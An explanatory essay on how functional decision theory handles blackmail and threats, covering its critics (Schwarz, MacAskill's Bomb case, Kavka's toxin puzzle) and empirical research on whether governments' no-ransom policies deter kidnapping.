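
Whether refusing is better depends on how much likelier payers are to be threatened than refusers. In mechanical blackmail, the damage is 1,000 times the payment, so refusing is better only if payers are more than 1,000 times as likely to be threatened. In counterfactual blackmail, one and a half times as likely is enough. Suppose the threatener in mechanical blackmail mistakenly threatens 0.09 percent of refusers and fails to threaten one payer in ten. Paying and refusing then both lose $900 on average, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

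FDT therefore sometimes recommends paying. If a threatener sends the same demand to everyone, t and e are both 1, and an FDT agent pays whenever c is less than D. It also pays in a case that Derek Parfit devised, in which a driver finds a man dying in the desert. She will take him to the city only if he promises to pay her $1,000 once they arrive, and she can tell with 99 percent accuracy whether he means it. Under CDT and EDT, he should keep his money once he is safely in the city. A man who follows either theory can foresee this, so he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him to die.

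Suppose he values his life at $1,000,000, and the driver mispredicts him 1 percent of the time, whether or not he would pay. If he would pay, he loses on average $10,000 from her mistakes and $990 in payments. If he wouldn't, he loses $990,000 on average. Under FDT, he should pay even when he is standing in front of a cash machine and the driver can't make him.

An FDT agent thus pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer without first deciding which of them is making a threat. It only needs to estimate how each would have acted if they had expected a different response. The counterfactual test for extortion uses the same comparison, so FDT, unlike CDT, gives an agent a reason to act on it after the proposal has arrived.

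At an error rate of 0.09 percent, the threatener mistakenly sends the letter to about one refuser in 1,100. She knows that the threatener misjudged her and that the program is running. Under FDT, she should still refuse and lose $1,000,000, because refusing does better on average across all the situations people might face. Critics of FDT regard this as absurd.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that CDT also makes an agent imagine something that can't happen. If the predictor is perfect, a CDT agent who has a letter and considers refusing imagines that the predictor has made a mistake, while an FDT agent imagines that the letter never came. Neither scenario can be real, so the dispute is about which impossible scenario an agent should use to compare its options. This seems right for a perfect predictor, but it doesn't help the refuser who has received a letter by mistake, because she actually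 has the letter and refuses.

### Why FDT also refuses in XOR blackmail

FDT and CDT both recommend refusing to pay in XOR blackmail, but for different reasons. In this problem, the recipient gets a letter only if her house has termites or she will pay, but not both.

CDT recommends refusing because paying can't get rid of termites that are already there. Under FDT, the recipient's decision also affects when the predictor sends the letter. If her decision function responds to the letter by paying, the letter comes when there are no termites, and if it responds by refusing, the letter comes when there are termites. FDT still recommends refusing, because her decision function doesn't affect whether there are termites, only when she gets the letter and whether she pays the predictor.

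CDT and FDT differ when she has termites, refuses to pay and then asks what would have happened if she had paid. According to CDT, she would still have had termites and received the letter, but she would have been $1,000 poorer, and the predictor would have broken his own rule. According to FDT, she would still have had termites but would not have received the letter.

Unlike in mechanical blackmail, the predictor's error rate doesn't affect FDT's advice to refuse, because paying never prevents any damage. A refuser may get a letter because of a wrong forecast, but the letter does her no harm.

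### What would follow if a function had a different output?

Under FDT, the agent imagines that its decision function has an output it may not in fact have. If the function outputs "refuse" when given a letter, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 7 × 8 is 56. Asking what would happen if it output "pay" is then like asking what else would be true if 7 × 8 were 54. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and decision theorists call the result a logical counterfactual. There is no accepted account of how to reason about them.

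Soares and Fallenstein describe one attempt, which uses formal proofs. The agent considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its policies and looks for a proof that following the policy leads to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof.

In retro blackmail without the chance to rewrite, the possible losses are zero, $100 million and $150 million. The agent first looks for an action that it can prove leads to a loss of zero. It can't prove this of paying, because the researcher would deploy the virus. It can prove it of refusing, because the researcher would run the same code, see it refuse and leave the agent alone, so the agent refuses. It doesn't need to be told where in the world its code is running, because the proof accounts for every place it runs.

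No computer could carry out this method's search in general, because it would have to determine whether a proof exists. The method also needs outcomes that follow with certainty, so it can't handle a threatener who errs 0.09 percent of the time.

A deeper problem is that in ordinary logic, a false statement implies everything. Suppose a program always chooses the worst of three options, which are worth 3, 2 and 1. Since it provably never chooses the middle option, one can prove that if it did, it would get 3. The method may therefore rank the middle option as the best. This error doesn't arise when an agent uses the method to make its own decision. If the agent could prove that it would not adopt some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome and would therefore adopt it, which is a contradiction. But this argument works only for one kind of agent, and it doesn't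 explain what it means to suppose that a program makes a choice it never makes.

The agent could use probabilities instead of proofs and ask how likely each outcome is, given that its function pays. But if it is sure that the function refuses, it is conditioning on an event with probability zero, the same difficulty EDT has with a perfect predictor.

Schwarz doubts that the supposition has to be a logical falsehood. An agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent who refuses in this situation. Such agents are possible, so nothing contradictory follows. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out because they assume that an FDT agent is certain it follows FDT and holds this fixed in every scenario. People rarely have that certainty. Someone who doesn't know exactly how she makes decisions can coherently suppose that she is a refuser, though a program that can read and fully analyse its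 own code may not be able to.

Schwarz's suggestion works well if the threatener examines the target directly, because if the target had been a refuser, she would have examined a refuser. Its implications are less clear if she has studied only a copy, because the copy might not have been a refuser even if the target had been. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal, in which an agent imagines using a different decision function. They rejected it because the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts the different one instead, which is the sort of supposition the proposal was meant to avoid.

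They call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is presumably contradictory. An FDT agent needs to answer a fairly narrow question, which is how a particular predictor's forecast would change. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that FDT is under-defined but argues that well-defined variants can do the same job. That may well be true for simple cases like mechanical blackmail, where everyone agrees on what the forecast depends on.

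### How similar must a rough model be?

Most threateners have a rough model of their target rather than its code. Applying FDT to these cases requires knowing how far such a model depends on the target's decision. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a later paper on FDT, states that a full version of the theory will need accounts of both "algorithmic similarity" and logical counterfactuals.

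Even exact copies of an agent can be hard to recognise, because a copy might be written in a different programming language or deliberately scrambled. Soares and Fallenstein also mention an opponent who does the same as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. This opponent's dependence on the agent is easy to describe because his rule refers to the agent. It is much harder to describe how a threatener depends on the target when he has formed an imperfect picture of the target from experience.

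FDT's recommendation can depend heavily on how well the threatener predicts the target. Suppose her forecast follows the target's decision with probability m, and otherwise she guesses at random, expecting payment half the time. FDT then recommends refusal in counterfactual blackmail if m is above 20 percent, but in mechanical blackmail only if m is above 99.8 percent. A target of mechanical blackmail that can't tell whether m is 99 or 99.9 percent therefore doesn't know what FDT recommends.

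A good record isn't enough to establish m. A threatener might forecast correctly nine times out of ten because she knows that people in rich districts usually pay. If one resident became a refuser, her forecast about him would stay the same. *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* offers a test that excludes such cases: a forecast depends on an agent, in the relevant sense, to the extent that it relies on correlations that would survive a different choice of source code for the agent. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter calls the principle good but imperfect, because FDT is supposed to apply to people too, and people don't choose their source code.

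Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) make progress on parts of the problem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. In their framework, two agents are similar to the extent that their policies share information. One measure of this is how much shorter a joint description of both programs can be than two separate descriptions. Agents can be similar without having identical code or access to each other's code. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent that considers simpler worlds more likely will always expect some similarity between itself and its surroundings, because a world full of similar agents takes less to describe.

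This gives a precise meaning to "similar", but these agents treat their choices as evidence, as EDT does. They cooperate with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma because cooperating is a sign that the copy will cooperate. FDT requires a distinction between a forecast that would change with the agent's decision and one that only tends to match it, and shared information alone doesn't provide that distinction.

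*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives a working procedure for policy selection. The agent keeps a list of candidate policies and a set of possible environments. It adopts the policy with the best worst-case result across those environments, and revises its beliefs after each observation. Its beliefs about the environment can depend on the policy it is considering, which is how the procedure represents Newcomb's problem. The same kind of dependence could represent a threatener who reads the agent's policy, but someone would first have to specify how that policy affects her forecast.

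The graph G gives FDT that information. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that decision theorists tend to use such diagrams as informal aids, and defines EDT and CDT with explicit equations instead. Each equation gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and random influences. A comparable treatment of blackmail under FDT would need an equation for the threatener's forecast, with the output of the target's decision function as one of the inputs. Statisticians have methods for working out from observation and experiment which variables belong in a causal equation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has such a method for logical dependence, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

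## Is refusal rational or only a useful disposition?

Critics of FDT generally grant that an agent gains by being known to refuse. They deny that this makes refusal rational for someone who already holds a blackmail letter. Applied to mechanical blackmail, their argument runs as follows:

1. The letter has arrived and the program is running.
2. Nothing the target does now can cause it never to have started.
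3. If she pays, she loses $1,000. If she refuses, she loses $1,000,000.
4. Someone who knows what each of her options will lead to should choose the one with the best result.
5. So she should pay, however useful it was to be a known refuser.

### A dollar or ruin

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money and he exposes her blackmail instead of paying, his secret also comes out, and both suffer. Donald does better to pay, and Stormy makes the demand because she knows this. If he were known to be irrational enough to expose her, she would leave him alone. Decision theorists have usually concluded that irrationality can be profitable, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that exposing her would be rational.

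Schwarz then lowers the price to $1, payable once, and makes the harm ruinous. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so even a committed refuser may receive a demand. The target is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks the target should obviously pay, and calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane". He admits this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

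Refusing to pay $1 looks foolish when ruin would cost the target $1,000,000, but the low price also makes FDT less likely to recommend refusal. If the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, FDT recommends refusing only if she mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Few people could be that sure of a blackmailer's accuracy, and an FDT agent who wasn't would pay.

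### The bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives a case with no blackmailer. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, who died long ago, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note explaining that she had predicted "right" and had therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

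CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the left box, because an agent whose decision function gives that answer almost always finds the box empty and saves $100.

Bomb has the same structure as mechanical blackmail, except that nobody profits. The $100 is the payment, and the predictor plants the bomb only if she expects the agent to pay. The threshold for paying is also the same. FDT recommends the left box unless the agent values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. If the predictor erred once in a thousand cases, FDT would recommend paying if the agent valued her life at more than $100,000.

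MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of the result of every option should choose the option with the best result. Someone might reply that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that an agent can be certain of her evidence, and that a version of the principle for near-certainty would support the same objection.

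A comment on MacAskill's post points out that his description doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If she didn't, she would have taken the left box. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake, and a theory that chooses policies tells her to pay the $100 and live. FDT gives the shocking advice only if the predictor was forecasting how the agent would respond to seeing the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* rewrites the case to make this explicit, and the objection still applies.

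Some defenders reply, much as Treutlein argued about XOR blackmail, that the agent can't tell whether she is the real one or the simulation. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog answers in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows she is real.

### Intending an act and doing it

Philosophers had much the same argument about nuclear deterrence. In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), Gregory Kavka considered a country that can probably prevent an attack only by intending to retaliate against the attacker's population. He concluded that it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. Retaliating would kill innocent people for no benefit, but intending to retaliate would probably prevent the attack. He also thought that a fully rational and good person couldn't form such an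 intention without first corrupting himself.

His toxin puzzle (1983) raises the same problem without a threat. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the winner is paid before the time comes to drink and keeps the money even if she doesn't drink. Kavka argued that a rational person who understands the offer can't win, because she knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink. An intention requires a reason to do the act, and the million dollars is only a reason to have the intention.

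If Kavka is right, a target who accepts the critics' argument can't protect herself by resolving to refuse, because she knows she will think it rational to pay once a blackmail letter arrives. She needs a trustee, a contract or some other device that takes the choice away from her.

David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is rational to carry it out, even if the intention was a threat that failed to deter. On this principle, the toxin drinker should drink and the target of blackmail should refuse. By 1994, he held a narrower view, on which an agent should abandon a plan if following it would leave her worse off than if she had never adopted it. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of FDT, observes that this later view recommends taking one box when both are transparent but paying the $100 in Bomb.

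The narrower principle supports keeping promises more than it supports refusing blackmail. The man whom Parfit's driver rescues from the desert should pay her, because he is better off than if he had never planned to pay. The person in the toxin puzzle should drink, because planning to do so made him a million dollars richer. But someone who resolved to refuse blackmail and gets a letter anyway will lose $1,000,000 if she keeps her resolution. Without the resolution, she would have lost only $1,000, so under this principle she should give in. A predictor who knows that she follows the principle will expect her to pay and will send the letter.

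Parfit argued that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he adapted a case from Schelling in which an armed robber orders a man to open his safe and hand over his gold, and threatens to shoot the man's children if he refuses. If the man complies, the robber may still kill the family because they are witnesses. If he refuses, the robber may shoot a child to show that the threat is serious. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, then tells the robber that he loves his children and would like the robber to kill them. Neither threats nor torture can now make him open the safe, so the robber can only leave. Parfit concluded that it was rational to take the drug, although what the man does under its influence is irrational.

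MacAskill proposes to judge acts and dispositions separately by applying CDT to everything that can be evaluated, including acts, characters and rules. Paying the blackmailer is then the right act, even though a refuser may be the right kind of person to be. He avoids the phrase "rational irrationality" because the two judgements are about different things.

His proposal matches much of FDT's advice about what kind of agent to become, but not in cases like retro blackmail, where a disposition acquired after the forecast can't influence it.

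Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than pay her, CDT tells him to expose her, and she has no reason to threaten him. Schwarz thinks evolution could have given people such feelings, so the fact that refusing is useful is no evidence for FDT. This explains how a causal agent could come to refuse, but it doesn't help Donald if he lacks that pride. In the $1 case, his pride would have to outweigh his ruin.

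### Whose losses count?

The simplest defence of refusal is that refusers rarely receive threats. Suppose the threatener in mechanical blackmail recognises everyone who would pay and mistakes 0.05 percent of refusers for payers. If she assesses 10,000 agents of each kind, they fare as follows.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who get a letter | 10,000 | 5 |
| Total loss | $10 million | $5 million |
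| Average loss among all agents | $1,000 | $500 |
| Average loss among those with a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The defence relies on the third row and the objection on the fourth. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents when averaged over a population. But he thinks a better test compares how the theories do in a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. Agents who pay do much better on that test.

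Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, defends the average over all agents. He argues that every decision problem should include a procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should judge theories by how their followers fare under the whole procedure. Bomb includes a predictor with a known error rate, so it implies a procedure in which almost everyone who would choose the left box finds it empty.

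MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities can give silly results. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Judged by her earlier probabilities, she should still choose avocado. Demski replies that she should use those probabilities to choose a policy, and the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like. This answers the sandwich case, but it doesn't show why an agent who has seen the bomb should still give weight to the possibility that the box was empty.

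*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* compares Bomb to a bet on a fair coin that wins $100 on heads and loses $10 on tails. It points out that nobody would criticise a theory for recommending this bet just because the coin lands tails. But the gambler accepts the bet before seeing the coin, while the agent in Bomb is more like someone who sees tails and then has to decide whether to hand over the $10.

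Bentham's Bulldog uses an example to argue that judging decisions by their average result over all agents can lead to extreme recommendations. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only the people he expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, which will be painful and bring them no further benefit. His predictions are right 99.9 percent of the time. FDT recommends cutting off the leg if being awake is worth the pain and the loss of the leg.

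This has the same structure as the case of the driver in the desert, in which many people find it reasonable to pay. Amputation is much worse than paying the driver, and in this case thirty years have passed. But the man in the desert also owes the driver gratitude and gave her his word. If people think he should pay for those reasons, their judgment gives FDT little support. If they think he should pay because he would otherwise have died in the desert, they have to explain why the same reason doesn't apply to the amputation.

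### Can "fair" be defined?

Any theory does badly against someone who punishes its followers. MacAskill mentions a world in which people burn followers of FDT at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem. A problem is fair, in their sense, if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour in that problem. MacAskill notes that Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that they can't define the class of fair problems precisely.

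Blackmail seems to qualify as fair, because the threatener cares only whether the target would pay, not how she decides. But Schwarz points out that each theory can interpret "depends" differently. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect.

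Bentham's Bulldog describes a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and thinks this problem is as fair as Newcomb's. Yudkowsky and Soares's description of a fair problem excludes it, because the gift depends on behaviour in a different problem. If someone combined the two problems into one longer game, FDT would count the gift among the results of taking both boxes.

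A decision problem is fair if any two agents with the same policy can expect the same results, whatever reasoning led them to that policy. Mechanical blackmail, Bomb and Newcomb's problem are all fair by this definition. A problem in which FDT's followers are burned at the stake is unfair, because a causal agent who refuses blackmail out of pride might have the same policy and not be burned.

This definition answers the charge that the blackmailer is merely rewarding one theory's followers. But it makes FDT's success almost automatic, because if results depend only on an agent's policy, a theory that picks the best policy will get the best results. A causalist could instead call a problem fair only if the results depend on the act the agent performs. In such problems, forecasts would make no difference, and CDT and FDT would recommend the same acts. Choosing between these definitions requires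 deciding whether to judge policies or acts, which the argument from fairness was supposed to settle.

Schwarz also gives a case in which FDT's followers seem to do worse even though nobody punishes them. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. Someone with the same father who follows causal decision theory has no children and avoids the misery.

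A defender could compare sons whose fathers used the same theory as they did. Most of the causal sons would never have been born. But a son's choice can't change who his father is, so this comparison again credits the theory with results that the critics consider irrelevant to his decision.

### What the evolutionary simulation tested

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to settle the question by simulating populations in which high-scoring agents were more likely to reproduce and low-scoring ones were more likely to die.

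The main game was a prisoner's dilemma with FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, which Topper used to represent CDT. Players get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 1. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90 percent of the time. FDT agents cooperate if the signal indicates another FDT agent and otherwise defect.

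In the first generation, with equal numbers of each type, FDT agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. FDT agents came to dominate the population, even after starting as a small minority, provided that random mutations occasionally added more of them. When the signal was right 60 percent of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than the defectors.

Topper also ran Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. FDT agents spread quickly against CDT agents when the predictor was 99 percent accurate, and they quickly took over in three of six runs with random prizes and accuracies. His other game was a guessing contest that also included agents who guessed at random. He left out EDT because of its problems and its unpopularity. A commenter on *Found Paper*, a 2023 forum post by the user "the gears to ascension", complained about this omission.

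None of the games contains a threat, so the simulation doesn't test refusal of blackmail directly. If the same method used the payoffs of mechanical blackmail, payers could easily do better than refusers. If the threatener were 99 percent accurate about both kinds of agent, refusers would lose $10,000 on average and payers $990. FDT agents would pay too, so they would have no advantage over CDT agents.

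Evolution also selects agents for how they behave, whatever their reasons. A simple program that sent the same signal as Topper's FDT agents, and cooperated whenever it received that signal, would have done as well as they did. Topper didn't include the sort of agent Schwarz recommends, who follows causal decision theory but cares about others or hates giving in.

The simulation also scores agents by their average results over all their encounters. Critics already accept that refusers can do better on that measure. In a long dispute about this point in the comments on *Found Paper*, one commenter describes a transparent box that contains either $1 or $100. When a perfect predictor expects the agent to take $1 if she finds it, he puts in $1 in 99 percent of cases. When he expects her to leave it, he puts in $100 in 99 percent of cases. Agents who take whatever they find average $1.99, while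 those who leave $1 but take $100 average $99. Another commenter replies that the best move depends on when one measures the results. Before an agent sees the box, she does best to commit to leaving $1, but once she has seen $1 in it, she gains a dollar by taking it. Simulating more generations of agents wouldn't resolve this disagreement about when to measure results.

### Does every theory break a plausible principle?

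*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* argues that violating something like Guaranteed Payoffs can't be decisive against FDT, because CDT and EDT each violate an equally plausible principle.

The argument against CDT uses a case by the philosopher Jack Spencer. One box always contains $40, and a predictor divides $100 between two others. If he expects the agent to take one of these two, he puts all the money in the other. If he expects her to take the $40, he puts $50 in each. As in the Adversarial Offer, at least one of these two boxes always seems a good choice, because its expected payoff is at least $50. CDT therefore tells her to take one of them, but the box she takes is nearly always empty.

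Now suppose she can either accept $10 or enter the room with the boxes, where the predictor will make his forecast after she comes in. She knows she would end up with almost nothing in there, so she accepts the $10. CDT thus leads her to take a sure $10 when she could have walked in and taken the $40 for certain. EDT avoids this, but its followers will pay not to learn the predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem.

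A causalist could say that the agent should plan to take the $40 and stick to her plan. The *Trilemma* replies that the same reasoning would justify planning to take only one transparent box and sticking to that. A better reply for the causalist is that a cautious agent who considers several sets of probabilities will take the $40. The same repair works for the Adversarial Offer.

Even without the repair, the cases aren't equally troubling. The *Trilemma* points out that causal agents take the worse room every time, whereas FDT agents in Bomb almost never burn. But that rarity matters only to someone who already judges policies by their average results. A critic will say that the agent looking at the bomb should ignore how rarely FDT agents burn.

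### The disputed premise

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that critics overlook the assumption that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. Some objections to FDT do concern that assumption, but in Bomb it holds because the predictor ran a simulation of the agent. Critics who use Bomb object that this dependence no longer matters once the agent can see the bomb.

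FDT's defenders and critics can both accept every figure in the table of payers and refusers. They can also agree that the target should have bound herself to refuse if she could, and that once the letter has arrived, paying leaves her better off than refusing. They disagree about the fourth step of the critics' argument, that someone who knows the result of each option should choose the one with the best result. Defenders reject this step when the best policy, judged before the letter came, requires a different act. Critics accept it without exception and treat the policy's value as a fact about what kind of agent it is good to be.

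*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise that accepts the critics' use of "rational". It treats refusal as loyalty to one's past self, and recommends committing now, as a general policy, to do whatever one would have wanted to bind oneself to do. Someone who has made this commitment refuses the blackmailer and takes the box with the bomb, though she admits that decision theory alone would recommend otherwise.

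This makes refusal easier to understand, but it runs into Kavka's puzzle. If she will regard paying as rational when the letter comes, she may be unable to sincerely intend to refuse. The essay gives a psychological answer, that people tell themselves to get up early and then do it even when they don't feel like it in the morning. It concedes that whether anyone could keep such a commitment in front of a live bomb is an empirical question.

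## Does being known to refuse reduce threats in practice?

A target gains from being known to refuse only if threateners choose their targets by how they expect them to respond. American officials have said that kidnappers do this. In 2012, US Treasury undersecretary David Cohen said that hostage-takers seemed to prefer not to take Americans or Britons (Jenkins, 2018, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*). He thought this was almost certainly because they knew neither government would pay. Researchers who have since examined the record disagree about whether he was right.

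### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested the claim on politically motivated kidnappings worldwide between 1978 and 2013. They compared the United States and the United Kingdom, which say they make no concessions, with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms. Most of the ten are EU members, so the last two groups overlap. Kidnappers won a concession, such as a ransom or prisoner release, in the following shares of cases.

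| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1 percent | 10.7 percent |
| United Kingdom | 10.9 percent | 10.4 percent |
| Rest of the EU | 18.8 percent | 21.1 percent |
| Ten conceding countries | 20.2 percent | 23.8 percent |

After 2001, kidnappers still won something in about one in ten American and British cases, and in fewer than one in four cases involving citizens of the conceding countries. The study therefore compares two groups of countries that differ in how often kidnappers win something, rather than countries that always refuse with countries that always pay.

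Brandt and colleagues concluded that kidnappers' success in winning concessions led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period from 1978. They used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate and estimates from the data when that rate shifted and by how much.

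In the passage that Jenkins quotes from the study, the 87 percent figure is the increase in kidnappings that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided by refusing. It compares what happened to them with an estimate of what would have happened if they had given in. Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a university press release, instead wrote that countries that negotiated faced up to 87 percent more kidnappings than those that didn't pay. Sandler told Horner that Americans would be the top target whatever their government did, and that conceding would only make matters worse.

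### Whom kidnappers take and whom they kill

In *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), the think tank New America came to a different conclusion using data on 1,185 Westerners held hostage abroad by terrorist, militant and pirate groups between 2001 and 2016.

| Nationality | Hostages taken | Murdered by captors | Share murdered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18 percent |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10 percent |
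| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4 percent |

New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens kidnapped, and attributed kidnappings mainly to instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Kidnappers took more Americans than any other nationality, followed by Italians (148) and the French (143).

Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking at the RAND Corporation in the 1970s and later helped families and companies in ransom cases, reached a similar view. The US policy dates from March 1973, when Palestinian gunmen held two American diplomats in Khartoum. President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The gunmen heard this and killed both men within hours. Kidnappers took 78 Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and at least 118 in the 1990s, so the announcement had no obvious deterrent effect.

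Jenkins's comparison of Latin American governments is also inconclusive. Brazil freed 15 prisoners to recover the US ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. The rising numbers suggest that the guerrillas had learned to expect concessions. But Uruguay refused such demands, and kidnappings continued there too, often for publicity and without any demand. Kidnappings declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, which Jenkins attributes more to the suppression of the groups than to any policy on concessions. Brandt and colleagues, by contrast, found that casualties among terrorists generally didn't reduce kidnappings.

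Jenkins considers the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it. But for a target choosing between the two policies, evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is also evidence that refusing leads to fewer kidnappings than conceding would, even if the total never falls.

### Why the record is hard to read

Raw counts don't show how many people were exposed to the risk. If there were four times as many Americans as French citizens in the places where kidnappers operate, the 225 American and 143 French hostages would mean that an American there ran about 40 percent of a French citizen's risk. Without figures on how many people from each country were in those places, New America's counts are compatible with strong deterrence or with none.

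Secret payments make the comparison even less reliable. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon, while publicly refusing concessions. The captors released some hostages and took others. A researcher who relied on the official policy would have counted the United States as a refuser, though the captors had good reason to think it would make a deal. Some terrorists also believe that rescues are cover for secret deals, so they may think a government pays when it actually refuses. Deterrence depends on what kidnappers believe, which neither databases nor official statements record.

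Many kidnappers also seem to take whoever they can get. Jenkins cites a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, who found that nationality influenced what happened to hostages but not who was taken. In some countries, criminal gangs seize people and sell them to terrorist groups. Kidnappers who learn a hostage's nationality only after capture can't use it to choose their targets.

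The number of kidnappings is also small, so a policy that prevented one in five would be very hard to detect. Kidnappers took about eight Americans a year between 1970 and 2016. Even if the underlying rate had never changed, the annual figure would have varied between about three and 14 by chance.

The changepoint study avoids some of these problems by following each group of countries over time, but a rise in kidnappings after a concession can have other causes. Jenkins mentions that al-Qaeda affiliates took many of their hostages in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to reach than Americans or Britons. Europeans could therefore seem to have been targeted because of their governments' policies even if the kidnappers ignored those policies.

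Ransoms can also increase kidnapping by funding it. A group with more money can buy more weapons and seize more people without considering who will pay. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a comparison of two West African jihadist groups between 2017 and 2023. The comparison found that ransoms led to more attacks in some cases but not others, though it didn't count kidnappings. Still, the funding gives governments a reason to refuse even if kidnappers don't predict who will pay, so evidence that ransoms do harm doesn't necessarily show that kidnappers select likely payers.

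### What if the threatener wants to be refused?

The threat game assumes that carrying out the threat costs the threatener something (k > 0), but a terrorist group may gain from killing a hostage. Jenkins describes groups that make demands they know a government will reject, so that they can murder the hostage and blame the government. Others hold hostages for publicity or as shields against bombing. Liu and Eisner (2024), in *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, studied 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012 and linked changes in their kidnapping to how far they acted like governments, for example by extracting resources from the population. Such groups may kidnap people to enforce their rule, in which case a reputation for refusing ransom gives them no reason to stop.

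Refusing to concede may also put hostages in much greater danger. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of other Western ones. Suppose the whole difference came from US policy, and conceding would have increased kidnappings of Americans by 87 percent. For every 100 Americans jihadists took when the US refused, they would have taken 187 if it had conceded. They would have killed 47 of the 100, but only about 22 of the 187. Refusal would have spared 87 people from captivity, but about 25 more hostages would have been killed.

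That calculation overstates the harm done by the policy, because jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans. British figures suggest that a hostage's chance of being killed depends heavily on the captor. Jihadist groups killed 32 percent of their British hostages and other groups killed 6 percent, although the British government's policy was the same for both. If jihadists would have killed more than a quarter of their American hostages even if the United States had made concessions, refusal would have saved lives on balance. The calculation also leaves out anyone killed with weapons bought with ransom money.

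France moved towards refusal in 2010, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came afterwards. But France also attempted more rescues, some of which ended in the hostage's death, and it kept paying some ransoms, so the deaths can't be attributed to refusal alone.

### Attacks in bulk

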